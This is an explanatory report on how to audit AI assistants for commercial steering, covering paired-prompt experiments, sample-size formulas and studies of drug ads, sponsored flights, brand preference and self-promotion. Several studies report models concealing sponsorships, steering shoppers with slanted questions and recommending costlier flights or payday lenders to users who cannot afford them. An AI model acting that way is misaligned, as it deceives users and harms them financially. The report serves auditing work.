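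Finally, the auditor repeats each version and scores the answers. Scoring is simple when the model has to pick one option from a list, but even then some answers may be unreadable. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) describes an audit in which software failed to interpret 32 percent of one small Mistral model's answers in a repeat test, though it had read all of that model's answers in the main experiment. If one version of a case produces more unreadable answers than the other, dropping those answers can create a difference between the versions or hide one.

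The effect is the difference in recommendation rates between the two versions. An auditor can also vary ordinary attributes in the same experiment and compare their effects with this one. In the audit of doctor recommendations, raising a doctor's fee from $90 to $190 lowered the chance of a recommendation by 20.0 percentage points, and raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased it by 31.4 points. If a sponsored label added 10 points in that setting, it would offset a fee increase of roughly $50.

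### How many answers are enough

For independent answers, a common formula for the number needed in each arm (with sponsorship and without) is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two recommendation rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

| Rate without sponsorship | Rate with sponsorship | Independent answers per arm |
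|---|---|---|
| 35% | 47.6% | about 240 |
| 35% | 40% | about 1,470 |
| 35% | 37% | about 9,000 |
| 35% | 36% | about 36,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. An audit with a few hundred answers would usually miss a 2-point effect, which is still worth finding because it would change 20,000 recommendations in every million.

Repeated answers to one case are not independent. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* reports that GPT-4o mini gave its most common pick about 97 percent of the time in the repeat test of doctor recommendations. After a few answers like that, an auditor would learn very little from another hundred answers to the same case.

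Pairing removes one part of the problem. Each case serves as its own control, so it doesn't matter that the model favours the drug in some cases from the start. But the effect of the ad also varies from case to case, and only more cases can average that out. The standard error of the estimated effect is approximately

√[(τ² + 2v ÷ m) ÷ K]

Suppose the true effect varies across cases with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (0.3), and single answers to the same case have a variance of 0.1. With 33 cases and ten answers per case in each arm, the 95 percent margin of error for the average effect is about 11 points. Raising the ten answers to a thousand only reduces the margin to about 10 points. Using the same total number of answers as the original design, but with 330 cases and one answer per case in each arm, would reduce it to about 6.

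These margins apply to conclusions about medical questions or shopping requests in general. If the auditor only wants to know how a model responds to the 33 listed cases, repeated answers to each one are enough.

### Drug ads in front of medical cases

In November 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a paired-prompt study of drug advertising in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that they tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 cases written by physicians. Each model received the case either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug ad, with the same patient details and treatment options. Jeannot (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* that in the main experiment the model had to choose one of four drugs, and the ad described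 its product without asking the model to recommend it.

The models chose the advertised drug in 35 percent of answers without the ad and in 47.6 percent with it, a difference of 12.7 percentage points before rounding. The odds ratio is about 1.7, within the range of 1.18 to 2.18 that DeJong and colleagues found for doctors who had eaten one sponsored meal. The two results are only roughly comparable, because targeting may account for part of the doctors' odds ratio.

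The effect varied widely between developers. Jeannot reports that the ads added more than 20 points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's, but had no clear effect on three Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The overall average of 12.7 points therefore depends partly on how many models the researchers included from each company. In four combinations, the advertised drug went from 0 to 100 percent of answers. This happened in two models with dapagliflozin, a treatment for heart failure.

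The ads mostly shifted the choice among treatments that were all appropriate for the patient. They did not clearly increase recommendations of plainly inferior drugs or of supplements without supporting evidence. This is reassuring about safety, but a drug company would still pay for a shift among appropriate treatments, because its competitors usually sell reasonable alternatives. The researchers didn't measure how the shift would affect patients' costs or health.

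The models' explanations give some idea of how the ads worked. Free-text justifications repeated 52.7 percent of the ad's arguments when the model chose the advertised drug, compared with 19.4 percent when it did not. Only 29.9 percent of the free-text answers mentioned the ad, ranging from 5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 56 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' stated confidence did not change.

Both accounts of the study describe a comparison between a case with an ad and the same case without one. Some of the 12.7 points could therefore come from naming the drug just before the question, and a neutral paragraph about the drug would have produced them too. That effect would still matter to a patient whose assistant reads ads, but it would need a different remedy, since a rule against exaggerated claims, for example, would do little to reduce it.

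The team analysed 258,559 answers, an average of about 650 for each combination of model and case, spread over several experiments. That is enough to leave little doubt about how these models responded to these cases, but the 33 cases are a small sample of the questions that patients and doctors ask. The researchers also tested only one ad and one question per conversation, and they did not test specialised medical assistants.

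### Sponsored flights

Wu and colleagues tested a more direct form of commercial pressure in April 2026. Their flight-booking test covered 23 models from seven families, and its system prompt encouraged but did not require the models to favour sponsoring airlines. In the first experiment, the user asked for a recommendation and the model had two flights to choose from. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and its competitor $500 to $700, with comparable schedules, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), in which Maier, Sopa and colleagues later repeated the experiment.

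Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. Rewording the system prompt in two different ways did not significantly change the result.

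These percentages are rates, not differences from a version without sponsorship. Few models would presumably pick a flight at twice the price without sponsorship, so the rate is probably close to the effect of sponsorship for most users. That is less certain for rich users. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the researchers equated the best flight with the cheapest, when a wealthy traveller might pay more for a particular airline.

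When details in the request suggested an economically privileged user, models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 48.6 percent for a disadvantaged user. Letting the models reason before answering widened this gap. The sponsored rate rose by 17.5 points for privileged users and fell by 9 points for disadvantaged users, though the fall was within the margin of error.

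To separate the user's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues gave the models exact figures for the user's wealth and the airline's commission. They then fitted the equation

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β · (cₙ − cₛ) ÷ w + γ · r · cₛ)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights are cₛ and cₙ, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. A large β means the model responds to how much the extra cost hurts the user, and a large γ means it responds to what the company earns. An extra $800 is 40 percent of the wealth of someone with $2,000 but 0.4 percent for someone with $200,000. Most models responded to how much the extra cost hurt the user, and the response to commissions was less consistent. But many models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could not make them recommend it much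 more.

Some recommendations were bad for the user. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21.4 percent of the time on average. When the user couldn't afford either flight, the average was 31.5 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the expensive flight to disadvantaged users in 93.3 percent of trials.

In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight and only wanted to book it. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative in at least some trials. GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so in about 94 percent of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. When models mentioned the alternative, they left out its price in 21 percent of cases on average. Older models account for much of that figure, with GPT-3.5 at 92 percent and Claude 3 Haiku at 87 percent, but Qwen 3 Next also left out the price in 24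 percent of cases.

Models were much more likely to leave out the sponsorship, which they did in 65 percent of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often among the leading models in the first experiment, but it left out the sponsorship in 98 percent of the cases in which it mentioned such a flight. A model whose recommendations are less influenced by a sponsor won't necessarily disclose the sponsorship.

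In the third set of tests, which did not involve flights, the ranking of models by how easily sponsors could steer them depended on the request. When asked to help with a maths problem, every model solved it, but Claude 4.5 Opus also mentioned a sponsored study service in 25 percent of answers and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47 percent. GPT-5.1 never did. When a user in financial trouble asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, which charge very high rates for short-term loans, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1 percent of answers. Every other model tested recommended them in more than 60 percent.

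Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives Gemini 3 Pro's sponsored rate for disadvantaged users as 27 percent in one place and 0 percent in another. The text reports that Claude 4.5 Opus brought up the sponsored alternative for 28 percent of disadvantaged users, but the matching table gives 56 percent with reasoning and 82 percent without. The broad pattern holds despite these discrepancies, but small differences between models are weak evidence.

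### Repeating the flight study on twelve models

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two of the original OpenAI models. They first rebuilt the test from the published description alone and got badly wrong results. Two of the three faults in this version involved the judge, a second model that both studies used to read and classify each answer.

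One fault was that the software allowed the judge so little text that some judges used it all on hidden reasoning and never gave a verdict. The sponsored rate came out at 4.7 percent, when the original results implied about 65. A second fault was that some models returned their answers in a separate reasoning field, so the software saved a blank reply and undercounted mentions of the sponsored flight. The third was that the judge could read the tested model's private reasoning. The word "sponsoring" appeared there because the model was repeating its system prompt, but the judge counted this as telling the user. As a result, the measured rate of concealed sponsorship was 3 percent instead of about 96.

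All three faults made the models look better behaved than they were. An auditor expecting good news could easily have published any of these numbers. Before trusting a low rate of steering, an auditor should read a sample of the raw answers and run the test on a model already known to follow a sponsor.

With the faults corrected, Maier and colleagues found that the ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17 to 81 percent. All ten recommended it more often to richer users. With GPT-3.5, raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 percentage points, while varying the commission between 1 and 20 percent changed it by at most 6. This supports the original finding about wealth and commissions. The researchers also emphasise that their regression's intercept for GPT-3.5,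 0.81, was close to the original 0.86. That match means little, because the intercept depends on how wealth is measured and the two regressions measured it differently.

The sponsored rate for the same 1,000 replies depended heavily on the judge. It was 47 percent with GPT-4o, 65 percent with gpt-oss-120b and 71 percent with GPT-4o mini. The gap was even wider for disclosure. Among replies to users who had chosen another airline, GPT-4o classified 33 percent as concealing a sponsorship, while gpt-oss-120b classified 5 percent that way. Rates from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable. A difference between two arms scored by the same judge is more reliable, because the judge's errors partly cancel if they are equally common in both.

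Maier and colleagues also tested what users could do for themselves. They added a short request to the user's message, asking the assistant to list all flights in a neutral comparison table and "then pick the cheapest acceptable one". The average sponsored rate fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent across the open-weight models and from 53 percent to zero for the two OpenAI models.

The 1,000 pairs from the open-weight models show how to score a paired test. In 465 pairs, the model recommended the sponsored flight without the request but not with it, and in 6 pairs the reverse happened. The other pairs had the same outcome both times and add nothing to the difference in recommendation rates, which is (6 − 465) ÷ 1,000, or about −46 percentage points.

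The paper's title, *Just Ask for a Table*, overstates the evidence for tables. The request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, so the experiment doesn't show what a table alone would do. A different request, which asked for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and no discussion of sponsorship, reduced the rate to 2.4 percent without a table. Asking for the cheapest option also works only if price is what the user cares about, and someone choosing a laptop or a blood pressure drug would need a different rule.

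The payday loan result was more extreme than in the original study. Maier and colleagues counted the ten open-weight models as promoting the lenders in 958 of 1,000 answers, and the two OpenAI models in all 200. They counted any answer that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it warned against the loans. After reading 30 answers, they estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2 percent, but 30 is too few to rule out an error several times larger. Even so, most of the counted answers must have been real promotions.

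### Changing the agent's role or its questions

An auditor can keep the products and the sponsor fixed and change whom the assistant works for. Wadi and Ma (2026) did this with shopping agents in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, they varied the party that delegates the task to the agent. They concluded, in the words of their subtitle, that "role assignment induces sponsorship bias". If so, the same model could pass an audit as a shopper's agent and fail it as a shop's agent, so an auditor has to test it in the role it has when deployed.

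In a similar test in the flight experiments, Wu and colleagues told the models to act only for the customer, only for the company, or for both equally. Many models adjusted as instructed, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Without extended thinking, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it much less often after all three instructions. When Maier and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-4o, the customer-only instruction lowered the rate from 45 to 26 percent. Telling a model to put the customer first is therefore not a reliable safeguard, and a company that relies on such an instruction should measure its effect on its own model.

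*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* studies steering through the assistant's questions instead. One model asks a simulated shopper a question, the shopper answers truthfully, and a separate recommender chooses between two products without knowing which is sponsored. In an example with headphones, both pairs score 6 out of 10 for battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable (10 against 4), but the other pair is better on a third quality (9 against 4). The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who mainly wants comfort will answer comfort, and so will one who mainly wants the third quality but cares little about battery life. The recommender then recommends the sponsored pair to both, which is the wrong choice for the second shopper.

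A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked the questions in 40 cases that the researcher had set aside for the final test. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40 percent of the time. The rate was the same under a mild instruction, which told the questioner that the platform would benefit from one product but to stay helpful. An explicit instruction to ask about the sponsor's strength and avoid its rival's raised the rate to 70 percent. Compared with neutral questions, the explicit instruction made the outcome worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

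The mild instruction showed no effect, which is encouraging, but the test was small. The 40 cases came from 20 situations, each used twice with the sponsorship reversed, and the analysis correctly treats the two versions as related. Seeing no change in 20 independent situations is still compatible with a true rate of change as high as 14 percent. The situations also shared one simple template, which weakens the evidence further.

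A judge read 20 conversations in which the assistant asked the slanted questions. It found the final recommendation consistent with the shopper's answers in all 20, including five in which the shopper got a noticeably worse product. When it also checked whether the questions had covered the main trade-off, it failed all 20. An audit of final answers alone would have missed this steering, so auditors also need to score the assistant's questions.

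### Is it bias to follow the operator's instructions?

View from the Wing reads the flight study as evidence that models follow instructions, as their developers want. On this view, the study reveals nothing wrong with the models, and a travel company that tells its assistant to promote certain airlines is responsible for the result, much as a shop is responsible for what it tells its sales staff to recommend.

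The user's position is the same either way, though the point about blame is fair. If an assistant recommends a $1,300 flight over a similar $600 one because of a commission, its advice has changed for reasons unrelated to the user's needs. That is commercial steering, whether the model was following instructions or biased. If a booking assistant's model was following instructions, the remedy is rules on what companies may put in system prompts, but a model that favors sponsors without being told to needs better training.

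Obedience also fails to explain several of the results. In the maths and payday loan tests, the system prompt instructed the model to promote the sponsors when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Once the model had solved the maths problem, it was not necessary to recommend a study service, and it is hard to see how a high-cost lender would benefit someone already in financial trouble. GPT-5.1 recommended sponsored flights despite an instruction to serve only the customer, but given the faults that Maier and colleagues found, that result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The drug ads in the Mount Sinai study contained no instructions, yet they changed the answers of most of the models.

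### What randomisation adds, and what it leaves open

Random assignment removes the targeting problem, which researchers who study prescribing needed rule changes and years of data to work around. It also removes the need to assume parallel trends, because the two arms differ only by design and by chance.

The trade-off is that the experiment doesn't involve a real sponsor. It measures a model's susceptibility, meaning how the model would respond if commercial text reached it in a certain form, but doesn't test whether such text reaches the model in a live product. The Mount Sinai team placed the ad in the model's input, but OpenAI describes ChatGPT's ads as separate from the system that writes the answers. If that separation works, the 12.7-point effect doesn't apply to ChatGPT's ads. It is more relevant to assistants that read search results, product feeds or tool output containing ads.

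*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of commercial influence on health information, found only two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand selection in consumer health, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering. Two studies are too few to rule it out. Measuring susceptibility is still useful because it helps investigators decide which routes to check in a live product and identify which models would do most harm if a sponsor's text reached them.

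The companies that run assistants could close much of this gap. They could remove the ads or partner instructions from a random share of real conversations and compare the recommendations, with the live system prompt, search and ranking in place. Shryock reports that the Mount Sinai researchers recommend that developers and health systems test their systems with and without promotional content. Outsiders can only approximate this test by copying the product's set-up, and their copy may lack the instruction that causes the steering.

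Most of the tested models are also out of date. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced the models that Wu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer versions have also replaced the February 2026 ones used in the Mount Sinai study. The rates for particular models are therefore historical and shouldn't guide the choice of an assistant today.

Newer models can still be swayed. GPT-5.6 Sol bought far fewer of the best products when Li and colleagues turned on sponsored placement. Alhamoud's *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* tests 19 persuasion techniques from advertising and communication research by applying them to the comparison articles that models retrieve from the web. The techniques shifted the product rankings of all seven models tested, including GPT-5.4. In the flight study, larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini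 families and, to a lesser degree, in GPT, but worse in the other four families, so more capable models aren't reliably better at resisting sponsors. An auditor who keeps the cases, random assignments and scoring code can run the same pairs on each new model.

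## Measuring brand preference when no sponsor is known

An auditor who examines a live assistant usually doesn't know which companies, if any, pay for its recommendations, and can only see that some brands come up far more often than others. A brand may come up often because the model's training text mentions it often, because its products are good and fairly priced, or because someone paid. Unless the auditor records how often each brand comes up now, nobody can tell later whether a brand's share has changed.

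Prescribing studies measure preference for a sponsored drug by its share of prescriptions in its class. In DeJong and colleagues' study of drug company meals, for example, rosuvastatin made up 8.8 percent of statin prescriptions. An auditor can calculate the same share for an assistant by dividing a brand's recommendations by all recommendations in its category. Prescribing researchers could also compare paid doctors with unpaid ones, but most people who use an assistant get advice from the same few models. The auditor therefore has to compare the share with something outside the assistant, such as the brand's market share.

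*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the services that seven models used when writing Python programs with those services' market shares. The programs covered 30 kinds of task. For cloud hosting, more than 30 percent of the programs used Amazon's services, close to Amazon's 32 percent of the cloud market. Only 2 percent used Microsoft's Azure, which had 23 percent of the market. However, the study covered only Python. If Azure's customers write more of their programs in other languages, the models' training data will contain less Python code for Azure than its market share suggests.

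### Turning answers into counts

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, developed a method called ChoiceEval to produce realistic questions. They started with nine types of consumer, such as budget-conscious shoppers and people who care most about the environment. GPT-4o then wrote 23 questions for each type on each of ten topics, including laptops, hotel chains and universities, for 2,070 in total. In March 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 all of these questions, starting a new chat for each one so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones.

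The auditor then has to turn free-text answers into lists of brands. Rienecker and colleagues had GPT-4o read each answer five times and kept the five names that came up most often across the readings. A human reviewer merged different names for the same thing, then checked 15 questions per topic and found no errors. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) used models from two companies as judges and counted a recommendation only if both found it. This rule misses some real recommendations, but it prevents one judge's biases from deciding the result.

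To measure how much two lists agree, researchers often use the Jaccard index:

J = brands on both lists ÷ brands on either list

Two lists of five brands that share three have an index of 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43.

Jack and colleagues asked 50 commercial questions 30 times each within a day, using GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search. Two answers to the same question had an average index of 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. If the lists are equally long, this means that between a quarter and a third of the brands change. Small changes of wording, such as "top CRM" instead of "best CRM" (a CRM is software for keeping track of customers), lowered the index to 0.288. When the new wording added a region or a type of buyer, the index fell to 0.135. When the two companies' models answered the same question, the index was 0.33, so a small change of wording altered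 the list about as much as switching to the other company's model.

Individual lists vary a lot, but in ChoiceEval the variation averaged out over 207 questions. When Rienecker and colleagues repeated the laptop questions five times, the overall brand rankings correlated at 0.95 or more for every model. An audit should therefore report totals across many questions rather than the answer to any one.

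Jack and colleagues go further and argue that tracking brand mentions over a fixed set of questions is unreliable. That is too strong for an audit of changes over time. If the auditor uses exactly the same wording each week, differences in wording can't cause a change between weeks, though other wordings might not show the same change.

The answers also depend on who is asking. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second paper, *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*. They wrote ten user profiles, such as an American founder with no outside investors and the owner of a small London business, and placed one before each of up to eight questions. Across 2,000 runs, the brands recommended to the same profile overlapped by 0.42 to 0.51 between two halves of the runs, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 between different profiles. Much of this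 difference is what a good adviser should produce, since a one-person company and a multinational need different software. But an auditor who changes the mix of profiles between two measurements will see brand shares change for reasons unrelated to payment.

The profile mattered most for mid-market brands. Between 39 and 75 percent of mid-market recommendations changed with the profile, compared with 20 to 29 percent for category leaders. These figures include ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers couldn't subtract for each group of brands, so the profile's own effect is smaller.

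Four employees of a company called Unusual wrote these two papers, which advise brands on how to get more recommendations from assistants and criticise tracking tools that other companies sell. Marketing firms have developed similar measurements. One is Share of Model, from the marketing agency Jellyfish, which measures how often, how prominently and how favourably models mention a brand. An INSEAD Knowledge article describes it, and two of the article's co-authors work at Jellyfish. These companies benefit if brands believe that assistants treat brands very differently and that the right advice can change this. Their numbers may still be accurate, but researchers with no product to sell should repeat the measurements.

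### A small example with coffee machines

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant 50 questions about coffee machines, four times each, and records the first choice in each of the 200 answers. The figures below are invented.

| Brand | First choices | Share of first choices | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 110 | 55% | 40% |
| Birch | 60 | 30% | 35% |
| Cedar | 30 | 15% | 25% |

Aster's share of recommendations is 15 percentage points higher than its market share. Before suspecting a payment, the auditor should check whether Aster is the better choice for many of the users who asked. Half of the questions came from users on a tight budget, and Aster makes the best cheap machine.

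| Type of buyer | Share of real buyers | Aster's share of real purchases | Aster's share of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight budget | 25% | 76% | 78% |
| Everyone else | 75% | 28% | 32% |

Within each type of buyer, the assistant recommends Aster only slightly more often than people buy it. The original gap arose mainly because budget shoppers asked half of the auditor's questions but make up only a quarter of real buyers. With the real proportions, Aster's share of first choices would be 0.25 × 78 + 0.75 × 32, or 43.5 percent. The remaining gap of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance in a sample of 50 questions.

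Market share is an imperfect standard because it reflects past advertising and old habits. If an assistant gave better advice than shoppers get elsewhere, its recommendations would not match market share. Independent product tests would be a better guide to quality where they exist. The auditor can also ask questions in which one product is clearly best on price and performance, as Li and colleagues did in their simulated shops.

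### How much fame explains

Every model in ChoiceEval had clear favourites. On average across the ten topics, GPT-4o included its most frequent choice in its top five in 75.9 percent of answers, Gemini 1.5 Flash in 71.2 percent and DeepSeek-V3 in 70.3 percent. Tesla appeared in about 90 percent of answers about electric cars. Marriott was every model's favourite hotel chain, but its rate ranged from 42.5 percent with DeepSeek to 77.2 percent with GPT-4o. High rates are less surprising in markets with few well-known companies. Samsung appeared in at least 91 percent of the smartphone answers, but it would be expected in a list of five smartphone brands.

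American brands did especially well. GPT-4o recommended American makers of electric cars about 2.4 times as often as Asian ones, although China's BYD sells the most electric cars in the world. Rienecker and colleagues, who work at either Oxford or a company called Stupid Human, conclude that the models favour American companies more than their market position warrants.

Another explanation is that the models treated questions in English as coming from Americans. For telecommunications, the favourite in all three models was Verizon or T-Mobile, neither of which would be much use to someone in Sweden, where the researchers were working. An auditor could separate the two explanations by stating the user's country in each question. If the preference for American brands disappeared for a Swedish user, it came from a wrong assumption about the user's market rather than a bias towards the companies.

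ChoiceEval can't show whether a famous brand wins because it is famous or because its products are better. *Incumbent Advantage* separates these two explanations with an experiment on skincare. It offered GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash ten products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. One had a real brand name and the other nine had invented names. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

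That advantage was easy to overcome. An invented brand with clearly better specifications than the real one won about 97 percent of the time. The researchers estimate that, on average across the three models, an extra 0.075 stars or a 7.3 percent lower price would let the invented brand win half the time. But the models differed widely. At the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92 percent of trials with GPT-4o mini and 83 percent with Gemini, but only 22 percent with Claude.

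In most of these trials, a brand's fame worked as a tiebreaker. That could still affect many real purchases, because competing products often have similar prices and ratings. Preferring a known brand isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone choosing between two seemingly identical face creams has some reason to trust the company with a reputation to lose.

### Brands that never appear

A third paper from the researchers at Unusual, *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), shows how unequal a baseline can be. The researchers sorted 533 brands into five groups by how well known they are in their field. They used industry rankings to identify the leaders, and start-up lists and company registers to identify smaller firms. They then ran 215 commercial questions roughly 37,000 times, mainly on GPT-5.4 mini and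 Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Group | Example | Relevant questions for which the brand appeared | Brands that appeared at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | Salesforce | 77% | 100% |
| Established challengers | Pipedrive | 60% | 100% |
| Mid-market brands | Copper | 23% | 88% |
| Specialists | Wrike | 8% | 52% |
| Regional companies | Pennylane | 3% | 48% |

The third column covers Claude Sonnet 4.6 with longer reasoning. It counts a brand as appearing if the model found it in a web search, even if the answer left it out. Of the brands that appeared, Claude recommended about 40 percent of the leaders and 13 percent of the regional companies. A leader therefore had roughly a 31 percent chance of being recommended for any one relevant question, and a regional company had less than a 0.5 percent chance.

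These differences affect how easily an auditor could detect steering. If an assistant that has almost never recommended a specialist brand suddenly recommends it in a fifth of its answers, even a small audit would reveal the change. A leading brand's rise from 31 to 36 percent would be much harder to detect, although it could be worth far more money.

A small brand can also suddenly appear in recommendations without paying anyone. When the researchers replaced Claude's built-in web search with another search service, Exa, the recommended category leaders stayed largely the same, with an overlap of 0.83. For regional companies the overlap was only 0.50, though that figure is based on few brands. A company that changes its assistant's search supplier could therefore suddenly change which small brands the assistant recommends. An auditor should save the assistant's answers and, where the product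 shows them, the pages it retrieved.

### When a model recommends its maker

Self-promotion is the clearest case to test because the auditor knows who would gain without needing a payment record. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank AI companies for work such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with performance benchmarks. The models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest tendency.

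A gap of 0.2 is equivalent to moving up one place in every fifth ranking. A benchmark that undervalued one company's models could explain the result for that company, but not easily for all three. But benchmarks don't measure price or ease of use, and models have little information about products released after their training. These factors could account for part of such a small gap.

Coding agents show much larger gaps. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code the same open-ended requests in the same software projects. OpenAI owns Statsig, a service for testing new features on some of an app's users, and Anthropic owns Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code.

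| Product | Owner | First choice of Codex | First choice of Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig | OpenAI | 20 of 75 answers | 0 of 75 answers |
| Bun | Anthropic | 4 of 30 answers | 19 of 30 answers |

Each product did better with its owner's agent, so neither product's general fame can explain the pattern. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28 percent of its answers but never made it the first choice, so a lack of information about Statsig can't explain the pattern either. But the sample is small. The 30 answers about Bun come from about ten combinations of request and project, each run three times. Ong also warns that documentation, training data and default instructions could all produce such gaps without deliberate steering. Each company may also have bought its tool because its engineers and its agent already preferred it.

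An experiment in *The Quiet Bundling* comes closer to finding the cause. Researchers gave Claude Code and Codex 25 programming tasks that required calling an AI model but didn't specify whose. Claude Code chose Anthropic's software more than 80 percent of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When the researchers ran the same Claude model, Opus 4.6, without the instructions and tools that Claude Code adds, it chose Anthropic's software only 22 percent of the time.

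The preference therefore came mostly from the product built around the model, not from the model's training. A likely source is a built-in description of how to use Anthropic's software, which the model referred to in its reasoning. The researchers didn't remove the parts of Claude Code one at a time, so they can't be sure. An auditor who tested only the bare model would have missed the preference.

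Choosing Anthropic's software by default can be reasonable advice for Claude Code users, who may well want to stay with Anthropic. It is harder to defend when the user has been told that a competitor is better. In one version of the tasks, where the request described OpenAI's software as faster and better documented, Claude Code still chose Anthropic's 88 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the model on its own. Codex mostly switched to Anthropic's software when the researchers made the equivalent claim in Anthropic's favour.

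An agent that promotes its own company in one task may not do so in others. The same two agents showed no meaningful favouritism when they graded code labelled as the work of the company that made them. Zhang and colleagues also found a mixed pattern in older models. For 15 kinds of task, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered a suitable service, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google's in eight. Most of the other models leaned towards Amazon, so Gemini's preference could be self-promotion. But Llama, which Meta makes, also preferred Google to Amazon.

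A model may favour its maker's whole industry. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in several domains, models repeatedly put AI first when users ask for recommendations. Every AI company could gain from such advice, but years of enthusiastic writing about AI would produce it even if no company steered its model.

### From a skewed baseline to evidence of payment

A brand's share of recommendations can be far above its market share for any of the reasons above, from its fame to the way the auditor chose the questions. The brand's owner may also have optimised its web pages without paying the company that runs the assistant. In the skincare experiments, one invented brand that added authoritative claims, such as made-up clinical evidence, cut the real brand's share of recommendations from 100 to 19.8 percent.

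A normal-looking baseline doesn't rule out payment either. A sponsor might pay to raise a neglected brand's share of recommendations to its market share, much as statin makers gave meals to cardiologists who would otherwise have prescribed less of the makers' drugs than average. To find evidence of payment, the auditor needs to know when the preference arose, where in the product it comes from and who agreed to pay for it.

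A change in a brand's share at a known time is more informative than a high share. If the coffee-machine auditor found that Aster's adjusted share had risen from 43.5 to 60 percent in the week it became a commercial partner, while Birch and Cedar had no new products or prices, payment would be a much better explanation than fame, because fame rarely changes in a week. The auditor should ask a competing company's assistant the same questions at the same time. If Aster's share rises there too, the cause is more likely to be a good review or a redesigned website.

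Comparing model versions can help locate the change. The auditor puts the same questions to the old and new versions, with web search turned off or with the same saved pages. If Aster gains only in the new version, something in the model has changed, but new training text could be responsible. Training text would be a weaker explanation if several commercial partners gained and none of their equally famous rivals did. If both versions give the same answers without the surrounding product, the auditor should look at the system prompt, the search results and the tools, as in the Claude Code experiment. Companies withdraw old models, so the auditor has to collect answers from the old version while it is still available.

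The most direct evidence would be a contract that pays for recommendations, or an internal instruction to favour a partner. A contract shows who had an interest and from what date, but as in the Practice Fusion case, it doesn't show how much the advice changed. If the contract names the products, an auditor who had been measuring them before the contract could estimate the change.

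## Auditing live assistants against lists of advertisers

To study a live assistant the way researchers studied doctors, an auditor would record which brands advertise in it and when, and compare that with what it recommends. Outsiders can see part of both records, because the ad and the answer appear on the same screen. But no published audit appears to have tested whether advertising changes a live assistant's answers. In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues knew of only one audit of ads in a live chatbot, which examined the ads and who sees them.

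### How simulated accounts work

The auditor opens accounts on the live product and gives each one a location and sometimes a conversation history. Software then types in the questions and saves everything on the page. The auditor can submit the same question on the same day from two accounts that differ only in their plan, country or profile.

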